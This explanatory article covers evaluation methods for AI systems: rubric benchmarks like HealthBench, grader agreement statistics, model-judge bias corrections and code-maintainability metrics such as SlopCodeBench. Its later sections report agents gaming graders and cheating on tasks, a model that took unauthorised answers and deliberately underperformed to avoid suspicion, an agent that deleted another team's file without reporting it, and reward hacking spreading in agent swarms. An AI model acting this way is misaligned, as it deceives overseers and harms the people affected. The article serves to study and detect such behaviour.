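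Specialist physicians answered the same questions with web access and no time limit. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary of the benchmark, compares their scores with those of ChatGPT for Clinicians, the OpenAI product from which the conversations come. On questions about patient care, the product scored 51.0 and the physicians scored 42.7. On writing and documentation, the product scored 64.1 and the physicians scored 32.1.

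Physicians scored oddly low on rubrics that other physicians wrote. Specialists may write poor notes, or the rubrics may list details that a busy colleague would rather not read. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right. As with METR's human patches, the low human score is a reason not to treat 100 as the level of a competent professional.

The new benchmark does penalize long replies, deducting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a reply of 4,400 characters loses about seven points. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) shows that a similar adjustment can change a model's rank. On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations from the original benchmark, KMed-31B ranked above GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 before the adjustment and below both after it. Its replies on that set averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

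OpenMFM also reports that the benchmark averages the scores of eight replies to each question. Averaging makes rankings steadier but, unlike worst-at-k, can hide one dangerous reply among seven good ones.

### What the authors did not foresee

Long replies score well on rubrics because it is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics they studied rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% went to checking for errors or unwanted content. In HealthBench the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

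The researchers then trained a small language model to earn as many rubric points as possible on medical questions. Three leading models compared its answers from before and after the training. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained about one point for completeness, but lost 2.9 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness.

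The judges were models, so the experiment doesn't establish what physicians would prefer. Training directly on a rubric is also an extreme case, and a model that has never been trained this way has less opportunity to exploit the gaps. But developers do adjust models to do well on HealthBench. *Cura 1T* (2026) describes a round of training aimed at the points a model tended to omit. The training raised the model's score on HealthBench Professional from 0.503 to 0.601, but some answers became so much worse that the developers undid the change.

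Rubrics can also miss a reply's merits. *OPD Before RL* (2026) quotes a HealthBench conversation in which a user asks how to relieve neck pain from leaning over a phone. One criterion gives six points for advising less texting and more calls. A reply that suggests holding the phone at eye level might help just as much but wouldn't earn those points.

*GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's priorities were set by hand, with no stated reason for ranking one item above another, and proposes generating criteria from medical guidelines instead. That would make the reasons easier to check. But guidelines are also written by people, and *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) argues that a benchmark that treats human opinion as the truth can't easily be used to identify a model that does better than the experts.

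No list of criteria can remove this limit, but an evaluator can look for what the list misses. Experts can judge a sample of outputs without the rubric, and the evaluator should investigate any clear difference between their verdict and the score. Reference solutions need the same scrutiny. While auditing tasks for FrontierCode 2.0, one of Cognition's agents found a security vulnerability in a solution that a project's maintainers had already accepted.

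## Checking human and model graders

Verdicts, comparisons and rubric scores all depend on a grader, and a grader can make mistakes or apply standards that few others share. The basic check is to have two graders judge the same work independently, then measure how closely they agree. Evaluators can compare a language model grader with human graders in the same way.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same answer. It can be high by chance alone when nearly every answer is the same, as on the Remote Labor Index. Cohen's kappa measures how much the graders' agreement exceeds chance. It is 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always agree.

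Suppose two reviewers each accept 70% of a set of patches and agree on 80% of them. If each had accepted 70% at random, they would both accept a given patch 49% of the time and both reject it 9% of the time:

chance agreement = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The reviewers achieved about half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

Graders with lower raw agreement can have a higher kappa, because kappa corrects for chance agreement. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), three language models sorted rubric criteria into types and agreed 80% of the time. Chance alone would have produced 65% agreement, so kappa was only 0.43. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians judged whether answers met each criterion. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, but chance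 agreement was only about 50%, so kappa was 0.51.

Disagreements on single criteria can add up to large differences in the final score. Rubric scores based on the two physicians' judgments of the same answer differed by 0.235 on average, where full marks are 1.

### Why reviewers disagree

Two reviewers can disagree because one of them made a mistake or because they have different standards. For example, a reviewer might accept the password-reset patch without noticing that its error message reveals who has an account. That reviewer will probably change the verdict once someone points out the message. But if two reviewers both notice that a patch has no useful test and disagree about whether that matters, reading the patch more carefully won't settle the disagreement.

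An evaluator can often tell slips from differences of standard by showing reviewers each other's reasons, or by giving them the same work again some weeks later. Slips are mostly random, so averaging several grades or taking a majority vote removes much of their effect. The user needs to know about differences of standard. If three of five maintainers would merge a patch, the evaluator should report the three-to-two split, because a contributor's patch might well go to one of the two who would not merge it.

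Borgohain and Mariathas studied the causes of disagreement among 186 physicians in 60,896 judgments, taken from the data used to check HealthBench's grader. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences between individual physicians, such as some being stricter than others, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. That remainder includes both real differences of opinion and inconsistency.

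The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when context was missing or phrasing was ambiguous, but no higher for questions on which medicine itself is uncertain. Filling in missing details is therefore worth doing, although it would remove only a small part of the disagreement. These results may not apply to other fields. Some of the translators who annotated errors for Freitag and colleagues were much harsher than others.

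### Setting up and validating a model judge

A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output. The evaluator gives it the task, the output and either a rubric criterion or a second output to compare, and asks for a verdict in a fixed format so that a program can count the verdicts. The prompt should not reveal which model produced the output. The evaluator must also record the judge's version and settings, because another judge may score the same answers differently.

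Before relying on a judge, the evaluator tests it on work that people have graded. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested its judge on 159 items, three drawn at random for each of 53 diseases or conditions. Three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics graded every criterion without seeing each other's answers or the judge's, and their majority vote became the reference. The judge passed if its score against that reference was at least as high as the lower quartile of the physicians' own scores, or if its margin of error included the physicians' average.

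A small sample makes the second condition easier to meet because it widens the margin of error. All the answers came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the test can't show whether the judge is equally accurate on other models' answers.

The score in that test was macro-F1, a measure suited to data in which one verdict is much more common than the other. The evaluator first calculates an F1 score for each verdict:

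F1 = 2 × TP ÷ (2 × TP + FP + FN)

For the verdict "met", TP is the number of criteria the judge correctly marks as met, FP the number it wrongly marks as met, and FN the number of met criteria it misses. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". In the HealthBench data, 77% of physicians' verdicts were "met", so a judge that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time. Its macro-F1 would be only 0.44, because it would never identify an unmet criterion.

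People whose labels are used to check a model judge should grade without seeing its verdict. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of whether AI recommendations exist in a catalogue, the form showed human labellers the judge's verdict. This may have pulled their answers towards the judge's and made the judge look more accurate. The sample was too small to rule this out.

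### How closely judges match experts

Patwardhan and colleagues based GDPval's automated grader on GPT-5 and compared its choices with the experts'. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project that trains open medical models, tested Google's Gemma-4-31B against physicians as a judge for HealthBench. *JHealthBench-L* reports a smaller check on 52 conversations.

| Source | Measure | Judge and experts | Experts with each other |
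|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues, GDPval | Agreement, with partial credit for ties | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| *MeditronFO*, HealthBench | Macro-F1 | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| *JHealthBench-L*, HealthBench subset | Macro-F1 | 0.667–0.674 | 0.728 |

The GDPval percentages are less impressive than they look. The formula gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. A grader that called every comparison a tie would therefore score at least 50%, and 57.5% if the experts called ties 15% of the time. The figures also leave out 12 of the 220 public tasks, which the automated grader often couldn't grade reliably because, for example, it had no internet access and could run only Python code.

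The two HealthBench results support different conclusions, but the larger one deserves more weight because it covers 29,511 cases. GPT-4.1, HealthBench's original grader, did slightly better still, with a macro-F1 of 0.709. A judge can agree with physicians more than they agree with each other without having better medical judgment. Each physician has some unusual opinions, so a judge whose verdicts are close to the majority view will match a typical physician more often than another physician would.

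The comparison also covers only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. Most of HealthBench's criteria are specific to one conversation, and judges can differ widely on those. *MeditronFO* reports scores from two judges that graded the same answers by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Gemma-4-31B gave 59.9% and Qwen3-30B-A3B gave 69.3%. On the benchmark's hard subset, they gave 34.4% and 50.2%. OpenAI had reported 53.0% on the full benchmark and 22.8% on the hard subset for the model at the same reasoning effort, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Scores from different judges therefore don't belong in the same ranking, even if each judge agrees well with physicians.

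A judge may also miss errors that no criterion mentions. A clinician audited 60 items from an earlier version of *MeditronFO*'s training data and found six factual errors. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B each flagged three of the six. When used to screen for bad items, Gemini flagged nine of the ten that the clinician rejected, but also 17 of the 50 that the clinician accepted. The sample is small, and a second clinician might have rejected different items.

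### Order, length, style and tone

To measure how much a judge favours whichever output it reads first, an evaluator can run each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and count how often the winner changes. If it changes in 15 of 100 pairs, those 15 verdicts reflect position more than quality, and the evaluator can record them as ties. Randomising the order and running each comparison once takes half as many runs and keeps the bias from favouring either model, but verdicts based on position still make real differences harder to detect.

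An answer's length can also affect its grade enough to change rankings, as KMed-31B's HealthBench results showed. Adjusting for length may penalise detail that the user needs, so it helps to publish scores with and without the adjustment.

Judges can also favour writing that resembles their own. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their grader matched the experts' judgments less closely on the work of capable OpenAI models, and they suspect this bias is the reason. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, however, the judge was about seven percentage points too strict on recommendations by its own developer's model and had no net error on the others, though the sample was only 14 items. The remedy in *JHealthBench-L* is to also report a model's rank under a second judge when the first judge comes from the same developer as the model being graded.

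To measure how much a confident tone biases a judge, the evaluator can rewrite a sample of answers to sound more or less certain without changing any factual claim. The difference in scores is the size of that judge's bias. The sample should contain only answers whose certainty makes no difference to the user, because some tasks call for confidence. A doctor who hedges about an emergency, for example, may deserve a lower grade. Giving the judge reference material and asking it to check specific claims reduces the influence of tone on the verdict.

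### Correcting an acceptance rate

If an evaluator knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct its overall result. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of a model's outputs. On a sample that people have graded, it accepts 90% of the good outputs and 30% of the bad ones. Then:

true rate = (accepted − bad accepted) ÷ (good accepted − bad accepted)

= (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50

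Of 100 outputs, 50 are good and 50 are bad. The judge accepts 45 of the good ones and 15 of the bad ones, for a total of 60.

Epidemiologists have used the formula since 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. With these error rates, the raw result is too high for any model whose true rate is below 75% and too low for one above it. The error rates also shrink differences between models, so two that are really 10 points apart appear only 6 points apart.

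A fairly accurate judge can still greatly overestimate how common something rare is. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. The judge recognised 87.1% of true matches and wrongly matched 3.2% of the other pairs. If it labels 20% of pairs as matches, correcting for these error rates leaves that figure almost unchanged. If it labels 6% as matches, the corrected figure is about 3.3%, and slightly more than half of the labelled matches are mistakes.

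The human grades limit how precise the corrected rate can be. Suppose the 90% and 30% each come from 100 human-graded outputs, and the judge has graded another 1,000. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the corrected rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ±10 points. Having the judge grade a million outputs would only reduce this to about ±9, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human sample. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) also points out that more verdicts from the judge can't remove uncertainty about its error rates.

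If people have already graded 200 randomly chosen outputs, the evaluator could simply report the share they accepted. The margin of error would be about ±7 points, which is smaller than the corrected result's. The correction gives a smaller margin only if the judge is right at least 85% of the time, assuming it is equally accurate on good and bad work. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

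The formula fails when the sample contains too few examples of one kind. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, people found only three invented items in one set of film recommendations, and three of the four corrected rates for that set were below zero.

It also can't make up for a judge that misses most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored an AI agent handling customers' transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. If such a judge caught one failure in five and raised no false alarms, a reported failure rate of 2% would mean a true rate of 10%. The company would learn almost nothing from a reported rate of 0%, because the judge might be unable to detect the failures that were occurring.

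### When a judge makes different errors on different models

Measuring a judge's errors once and using the same correction for every model saves on expensive human grades, but it works only if the judge makes the same mistakes on all of them. Suppose models A and B both produce good work 50% of the time. The judge accepts 90% of the good outputs from either, but B writes more convincingly, so the judge accepts 50% of B's bad outputs and only 30% of A's. Its raw acceptance rates are 60% for A and 70% for B. Correcting both with A's error rates gives the right score for A, 50%, but gives B (0.70 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 67%. The correction therefore increases B's false lead from 10 points to 17.

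*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used exam questions with known answers to compare judges' estimates with true scores. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Without correction, two judges put Gemma behind by 12.7 and 11.5 points. With a shared correction, they put it behind by 33.0 and 21.8 points, and the margins of error excluded any lead for Gemma.

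The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's biology answers. Youden's J measures how well a judge separates good answers from bad ones. It is the share of good answers the judge accepts minus the share of bad answers it accepts. In the invented example above, J is 60 points for model A. For the judge Mistral Large, it was 38 points on Qwen's answers but only 9 on Gemma's, where the judge was close to guessing. Dividing by such a small number magnifies every error.

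Fiedler got better results from prediction-powered inference, which needs human grades for each model. The method starts with the average human grade on a sample of the model's outputs, then adjusts it by the difference between the judge's average on the full set and its average on the sample. If the judge is poor, this adjustment gets little weight. On the biology questions, the method put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points rather than 4.8.

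The two methods fail under different conditions. Lee and colleagues show that the older formula still works when the share of good work in the human-graded sample differs from the share in the full set, which biases the newer method. But their result assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether the work is good. This may not hold when the models write differently, because judges can be biased towards length or a familiar style. An evaluator comparing models should therefore have people grade some of each model's work and report the judge's error rates for each model.

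A shared correction can be wrong even when the judges' error rates are similar for both models. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the judges' errors did not clearly differ between them, but the shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind.

### Training a model on its grades

Developers also use graders to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader accepts some kind of bad work, training can teach the model to produce it, as happened to the small medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on rubrics. The grader's error rates then change too. A grader that accepted 30% of the model's bad answers before training may accept far more afterwards, so an evaluator has to measure the grader's error rates again on new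 outputs.

A model may also learn, more generally, to put the grader's wishes first. This is hard to detect, because a model that aims to please the grader and one that aims to help the user behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart, working with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

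The researchers made two copies of each version of the model and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, while the other copy learned the reverse. If both copies wrote in the style the grader supposedly preferred, the model was following the grader over users. Over 14 coding tests, this tendency grew as training went on, whether the grader's preference conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The model's choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on some tests and mixed on others.

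In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then needed that tool to finish the task. A late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

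Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please a particular party. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests it failed to show that the model trained to please users put them above the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that model. The o3 results also come from unfinished versions of the model, so we can't tell from them how often the released version behaved this way. Even so, they show that good behaviour under a grader can depend on what the model believes the grader wants, which can't be detected from that grader's score.

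### Checking how a score was earned

Some agents go further and cheat. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, reports in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In early December 2026, the rates, averaged over 25 scenarios, ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two of Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs.

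*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A grader that measured only free space would have passed the agent.

Cheating also depends on the instructions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round after being told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Rejecting a cheat didn't stop it from spreading. After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

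An implausibly high score is one warning sign of cheating, but a lower score doesn't rule it out. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's testing in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Evaluators therefore need to read the transcript, the record of what the agent did. For large numbers of runs, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a model to look for cheating in each transcript, and has tested that model on cases people had already identified. NIST, the US standards agency, has people confirm each successful cheat its review tool finds. Both agencies warn that they may miss some cheating, so their counts are minimums. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in the tasks and uses a program to detect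 when an agent takes them, so it doesn't rely on a reader. This method reliably counts uses of the planted shortcuts, but it can miss shortcuts that an agent invents.

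## Measuring maintainability from the structure of code

Reviewers are expensive, and evaluators have to check model judges against them. For software, a program can instead measure features of the code itself, such as how many branches a function has or how much of the code repeats.

The international standard ISO/IEC 25010 defines maintainability as how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify a product. It divides the quality into five parts:

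- modularity: a change to one component has little effect on the others
- reusability: a component can serve in more than one system
- analysability: someone can find the cause of a fault, or work out what a change would affect
- modifiability: someone can change the code without breaking it or making it worse
- testability: someone can set up tests for it and tell whether it passes.

Claude's version of the `LOG_WARNING()` patch is weak in modifiability because some lines bypass the helper. The standard gives no formula for any of the five parts of maintainability, so evaluators count features of the code that they expect to correlate with each part.

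### Counting branches and copies

Most of these measures are static, meaning that a program reads the code without running it. The best known is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. To calculate it, start at one and add one for every decision, such as an `if` or a loop. This invented function sets the price of a cinema ticket:

```python
def price(age, member):
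    total = 20
    if age < 12:
        total = 10
    if member:
        total = total - 2
    return total
```

A function with two decisions has a complexity of 3. A function with a complexity of 30 is usually harder to follow and needs more tests. Many programmers treat anything above 10 as a warning sign.

Duplication is the share of lines that repeat code elsewhere in the project. If three functions contain the same faulty date calculation, someone has to find and fix all three. The Maintainability Index, from 1992, combines the length of the code, its cyclomatic complexity, and the number and variety of its symbols into one score. The score is useful for a quick look at a large project, but a drop in it doesn't show what went wrong.

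Evaluators like static measures because they are cheap, give the same result every time and need no reviewer. They can also cover far more code than a panel of reviewers could read. METR's four maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, while *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) scored 2,869 versions of agents' programs and 13,667 versions of human projects.

### Agents that extend their own code

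SlopCodeBench has 36 handwritten programming problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of a problem, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later checkpoint, it receives new requirements and its own code from the previous checkpoint, but no record of the earlier conversation.

In one problem, an agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third searches by the structure of the code rather than its text, the fourth makes automatic corrections, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the first version, instead of keeping it in one replaceable part, has to rewrite much of the code later.

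The instructions describe only the program's commands and output. The agent decides how to organise the code and never sees the tests. The tests run the finished program and don't call its internal functions, so they can't fail a solution for using the wrong function name, as SWE-bench's tests did with `get_annotation`.

A checkpoint counts as solved only if the program passes all its tests and all those from earlier checkpoints. GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, solving 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%). No model solved every checkpoint of any problem. The rule is harsh because an agent that never repairs an early mistake also fails every later checkpoint. GPT-5.5's result rises to 28.1% without the earlier tests, and to 66.8% on the tests of behaviour that the instructions state or show. The remaining tests include edge cases that the agent has to infer. A second author reviewed each problem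 for fairness, but Orlanski and colleagues give no results for human programmers on the same tasks, so it is hard to say how many of those cases a good programmer would have foreseen.

### Erosion and verbosity

Alongside the tests, the benchmark measures two ways in which code gets worse. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. Each function has a mass:

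mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and two functions with a complexity of 5 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200, and the small ones have a mass of 5 × √25 = 25 each. Only the large function exceeds the limit, so erosion is its share of the total mass, 200 ÷ 250 = 0.8. The square root keeps length from dominating, since a function four times as long has only twice the mass at the same complexity.

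Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or repeated:

verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code ÷ all lines

A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once. If a 100-line program has 20 wasteful lines and 15 duplicated lines, and five lines are both, its verbosity is 0.30. Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 rules for wasteful patterns. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped fund the research, gives examples on its *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard. One rule flags `a < b and b < c`, which Python programmers can shorten to `a < b < c`.

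Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 at the start to 23.7 at the end. Agents tended to add new logic to existing functions. In a problem called forge, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. Users can type an option as `--role admin` or `--role=admin`. The first version used Python's standard library to handle both forms. The last version had separate branches for the two forms, repeated for each of seven options, although one shared function could have handled them all.

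### The comparison with human projects

To see whether this is normal, Orlanski and colleagues measured up to 30 saved versions of each of 473 open-source Python projects.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share with rising erosion | 77% | 53% |
| Share with rising verbosity | 75.5% | 68% |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
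| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |

Hobby projects with few followers averaged 0.33 for erosion and 0.21 for verbosity, about the same as the rest, so unusual tidiness in famous projects doesn't explain the difference in level.

The comparison of trends is weaker, because verbosity also rose in most human projects and the steps being compared are different. An agent's step adds a feature to a small, young program, while a human project's step is the interval between two versions picked at random from a history that may span decades. In a large project, even a badly written feature barely changes the average.

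This is also not human reference work in the sense of METR's study, because the people were not doing the agents' tasks. Many of the 36 problems are command-line tools, which need a function to sort through the user's options and may score badly whoever writes them. If programmers solved a few of the same problems, their scores would show how much of the gap comes from the agents.

### What quality instructions changed

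The agents in the main results were told only to solve the task. Orlanski and colleagues also gave three GPT models an "anti-slop" prompt listing habits to avoid. The table shows each result without and with the prompt.

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints solved | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% | $0.66 → $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% | $0.72 → $0.90 |
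| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | $1.51 → $1.68 |

The prompt reduced erosion by between a third and more than a half, and verbosity by roughly a third. With it, code from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had less erosion than the average human project. A different prompt, which told the agent to plan before coding, affected structure less and lowered the share of solved checkpoints by 3.6 percentage points on average.

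With either prompt, the code started out tidier but usually got worse from one checkpoint to the next, much as it did without the prompts. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better code than it started with.

The lower scores need careful reading because the prompt nearly describes the measures. It forbids oversized functions, long chains of `if` and `else`, and variables used only once. The experiment therefore shows that agents can follow instructions about structure, but not that the resulting code is easier to extend. In fact, GPT-5.5 solved fewer checkpoints with the prompt (18) than without it (29), though some of that difference may be chance, since each figure comes from a single run.

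### Newer models

Snorkel AI's leaderboard had added several newer models by November 2026, though not GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model and reasoning effort | Checkpoints solved | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
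| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |

The best result has risen by only three checkpoints since GPT-5.5, while scores on many other coding benchmarks have climbed steeply. Either the models still miss the same edge cases, or some of the tests require behavior that nobody could infer. An audit like the one OpenAI did of SWE-bench would help determine which.

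The structure of AI-written code has improved unevenly. At its highest effort, GPT-6 Astra writes code that is less verbose than the average human project but still considerably more eroded. With extra effort, Opus 5.5 wrote much tidier code at four times the cost, but it didn't solve more checkpoints. A comparison of erosion in two models' code is therefore of little use unless it includes the effort level.

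Verbosity scores also depend on the list of wasteful patterns and how the program counts them, so static measures like this one are repeatable only while the rules stay the same. An earlier version of Snorkel AI's leaderboard listed a verbosity of 0.27, rather than 0.32, for what appears to be the same GPT-5.5 run, with an identical erosion score. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less verbose than GPT-5.4 Mini in the earlier version and slightly more verbose in the later one.

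### Needle in the Repo

Erosion and verbosity use the same formulas for every program, so they can't measure whether a change follows the design of a particular project. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a separate structural check for each task. The benchmark has 21 probes, each a small C++ project with a requested change. A solution must pass both hidden tests of behaviour and the structural check.

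In one probe, the agent extends a function that adds two numbers, first for whole numbers, then for decimals, then for very large whole numbers. Of 23 configurations (a model used either as an agent or through direct calls), 17 wrote a new copy for each type of number:

```cpp
int    add(int a, int b)       { return a + b; }
double add(double a, double b) { return a + b; }
```

A C++ template covers them all with one definition:

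```cpp
template <typename T>
T add(T a, T b) { return a + b; }
```

Both versions pass the tests. The structural check searches the code for a general definition, such as a template, and fails any solution with more than one type-specific copy.

Another probe uses a project that already has code for reading and validating search filters. The agent has to add support for filters in a new short form, `status=open, priority=3`. A good solution converts the text and passes it to the existing code, while the tempting shortcut is to write separate code to read the new form. The check looks for signs of this duplication, such as a command for turning text into numbers outside the validation code. Zhu and colleagues tried each check on good solutions, typical shortcuts and near misses until it reliably separated them.

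The average configuration solved 36.2% of the probes. The best two, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 working as agents, solved 57.1%. The solve rate was 20.6% when the change came in several steps, each built on the last, compared with 53.5% for single-step probes.

Difficulty also varied greatly between the nine dimensions of maintainability that the probes cover:

| Dimension | What a good change does | Pass rate |
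|---|---|---|
| Dependency control | Makes each part rely only on what it needs | 4% |
| Responsibility decomposition | Keeps separate jobs in separate parts | 15% |
| Interface discipline | Keeps connections narrow and parts interchangeable | 26% |
| Reuse | Uses code the project already has | 32% |
| Extension structure | Adds features without piling up special cases | 41% |
| Testability | Keeps time and randomness under a test's control | 45% |
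| Change locality | Confines a small change to one place | 48% |
| Side-effect isolation | Keeps logging and file access out of the main logic | 48% |
| State ownership | Gives each piece of changing data one owner | 59% |

The models did worst when they had to respect how the whole project was organized. But each of these rates is based on only two or three probes, and every configuration attempted each probe once.

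Passing the tests was an unreliable sign of good structure. Of 483 attempts, 64 (13.3%) passed the tests but failed the structural check. Those 64 were about 27% of the attempts that passed the tests.

The overall scores are low partly because the agents could read files but couldn't run anything. They couldn't test whether their code compiled, and in 8.7% of attempts it didn't. Some of the checks may also be too strict. One looks for a new type with a name like `SortView` because the project's existing types follow that pattern, so a sound design with a different kind of name could fail. Five of the probes were not solved by any configuration, and experienced C++ programmers should check whether they are fair.

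### Good code with bad scores

A structural measure can penalise code that suits its setting. The template in the `add` example also accepts text, which C++ joins with a plus sign, so a team that wants to allow exactly four types of number might reasonably prefer four short definitions. The transformers library, from the AI company Hugging Face, has a verbosity of 0.45, slightly above the agents' average. It repeats a lot of code because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of AI models, but this lets someone change one family without affecting the rest. The respected library scikit-learn has very low verbosity (0.09) but above-average erosion (0.41).

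The ISO definition refers to the intended maintainers, and a formula doesn't account for them. The SlopCodeBench project page, *slop code bench*, describes "slop" as an informal name for surface patterns, not a verdict on overall quality. In *If coding is solved, what now?*, an essay from the software company Earendil, Sebastian (2026) argues that recognising sloppy code often takes human intuition and taste.

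An agent can also improve its score without improving the code. The function with a complexity of 20 in the erosion example contains 19 decisions. Splitting it into three consecutive pieces with seven, six and six decisions gives complexities of 8, 7 and 7, all below the limit, and erosion drops from 0.8 to zero. But a reader then has to follow three functions that make sense only together. Because erosion is a share, padding the code also lowers it. Ten more small functions with a mass of 25 each would halve it to 0.4. The verbosity score would detect this padding if the added functions resembled each other. These tricks matter most when developers train a model on the score or describe the score in the model's instructions.

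Even a score that nobody has gamed is useful only if it predicts problems or higher costs later, and SlopCodeBench's data give little evidence that erosion does. Erosion's correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint was −0.02, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The number of lines in the program, a measure that requires no theory of good design, had a stronger correlation of −0.21. It was also more closely related to the cost of the next checkpoint, with a correlation of 0.50 compared with 0.17 for erosion.

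## Measuring maintainability by the cost of later changes

Erosion scores hardly predicted which programs agents would struggle to extend. A more direct way to measure maintainability is to have someone make the next change. The evaluator gives a successor (a person or an agent) the finished work and a new requirement, then records whether the change succeeds, how long it takes and what else breaks.

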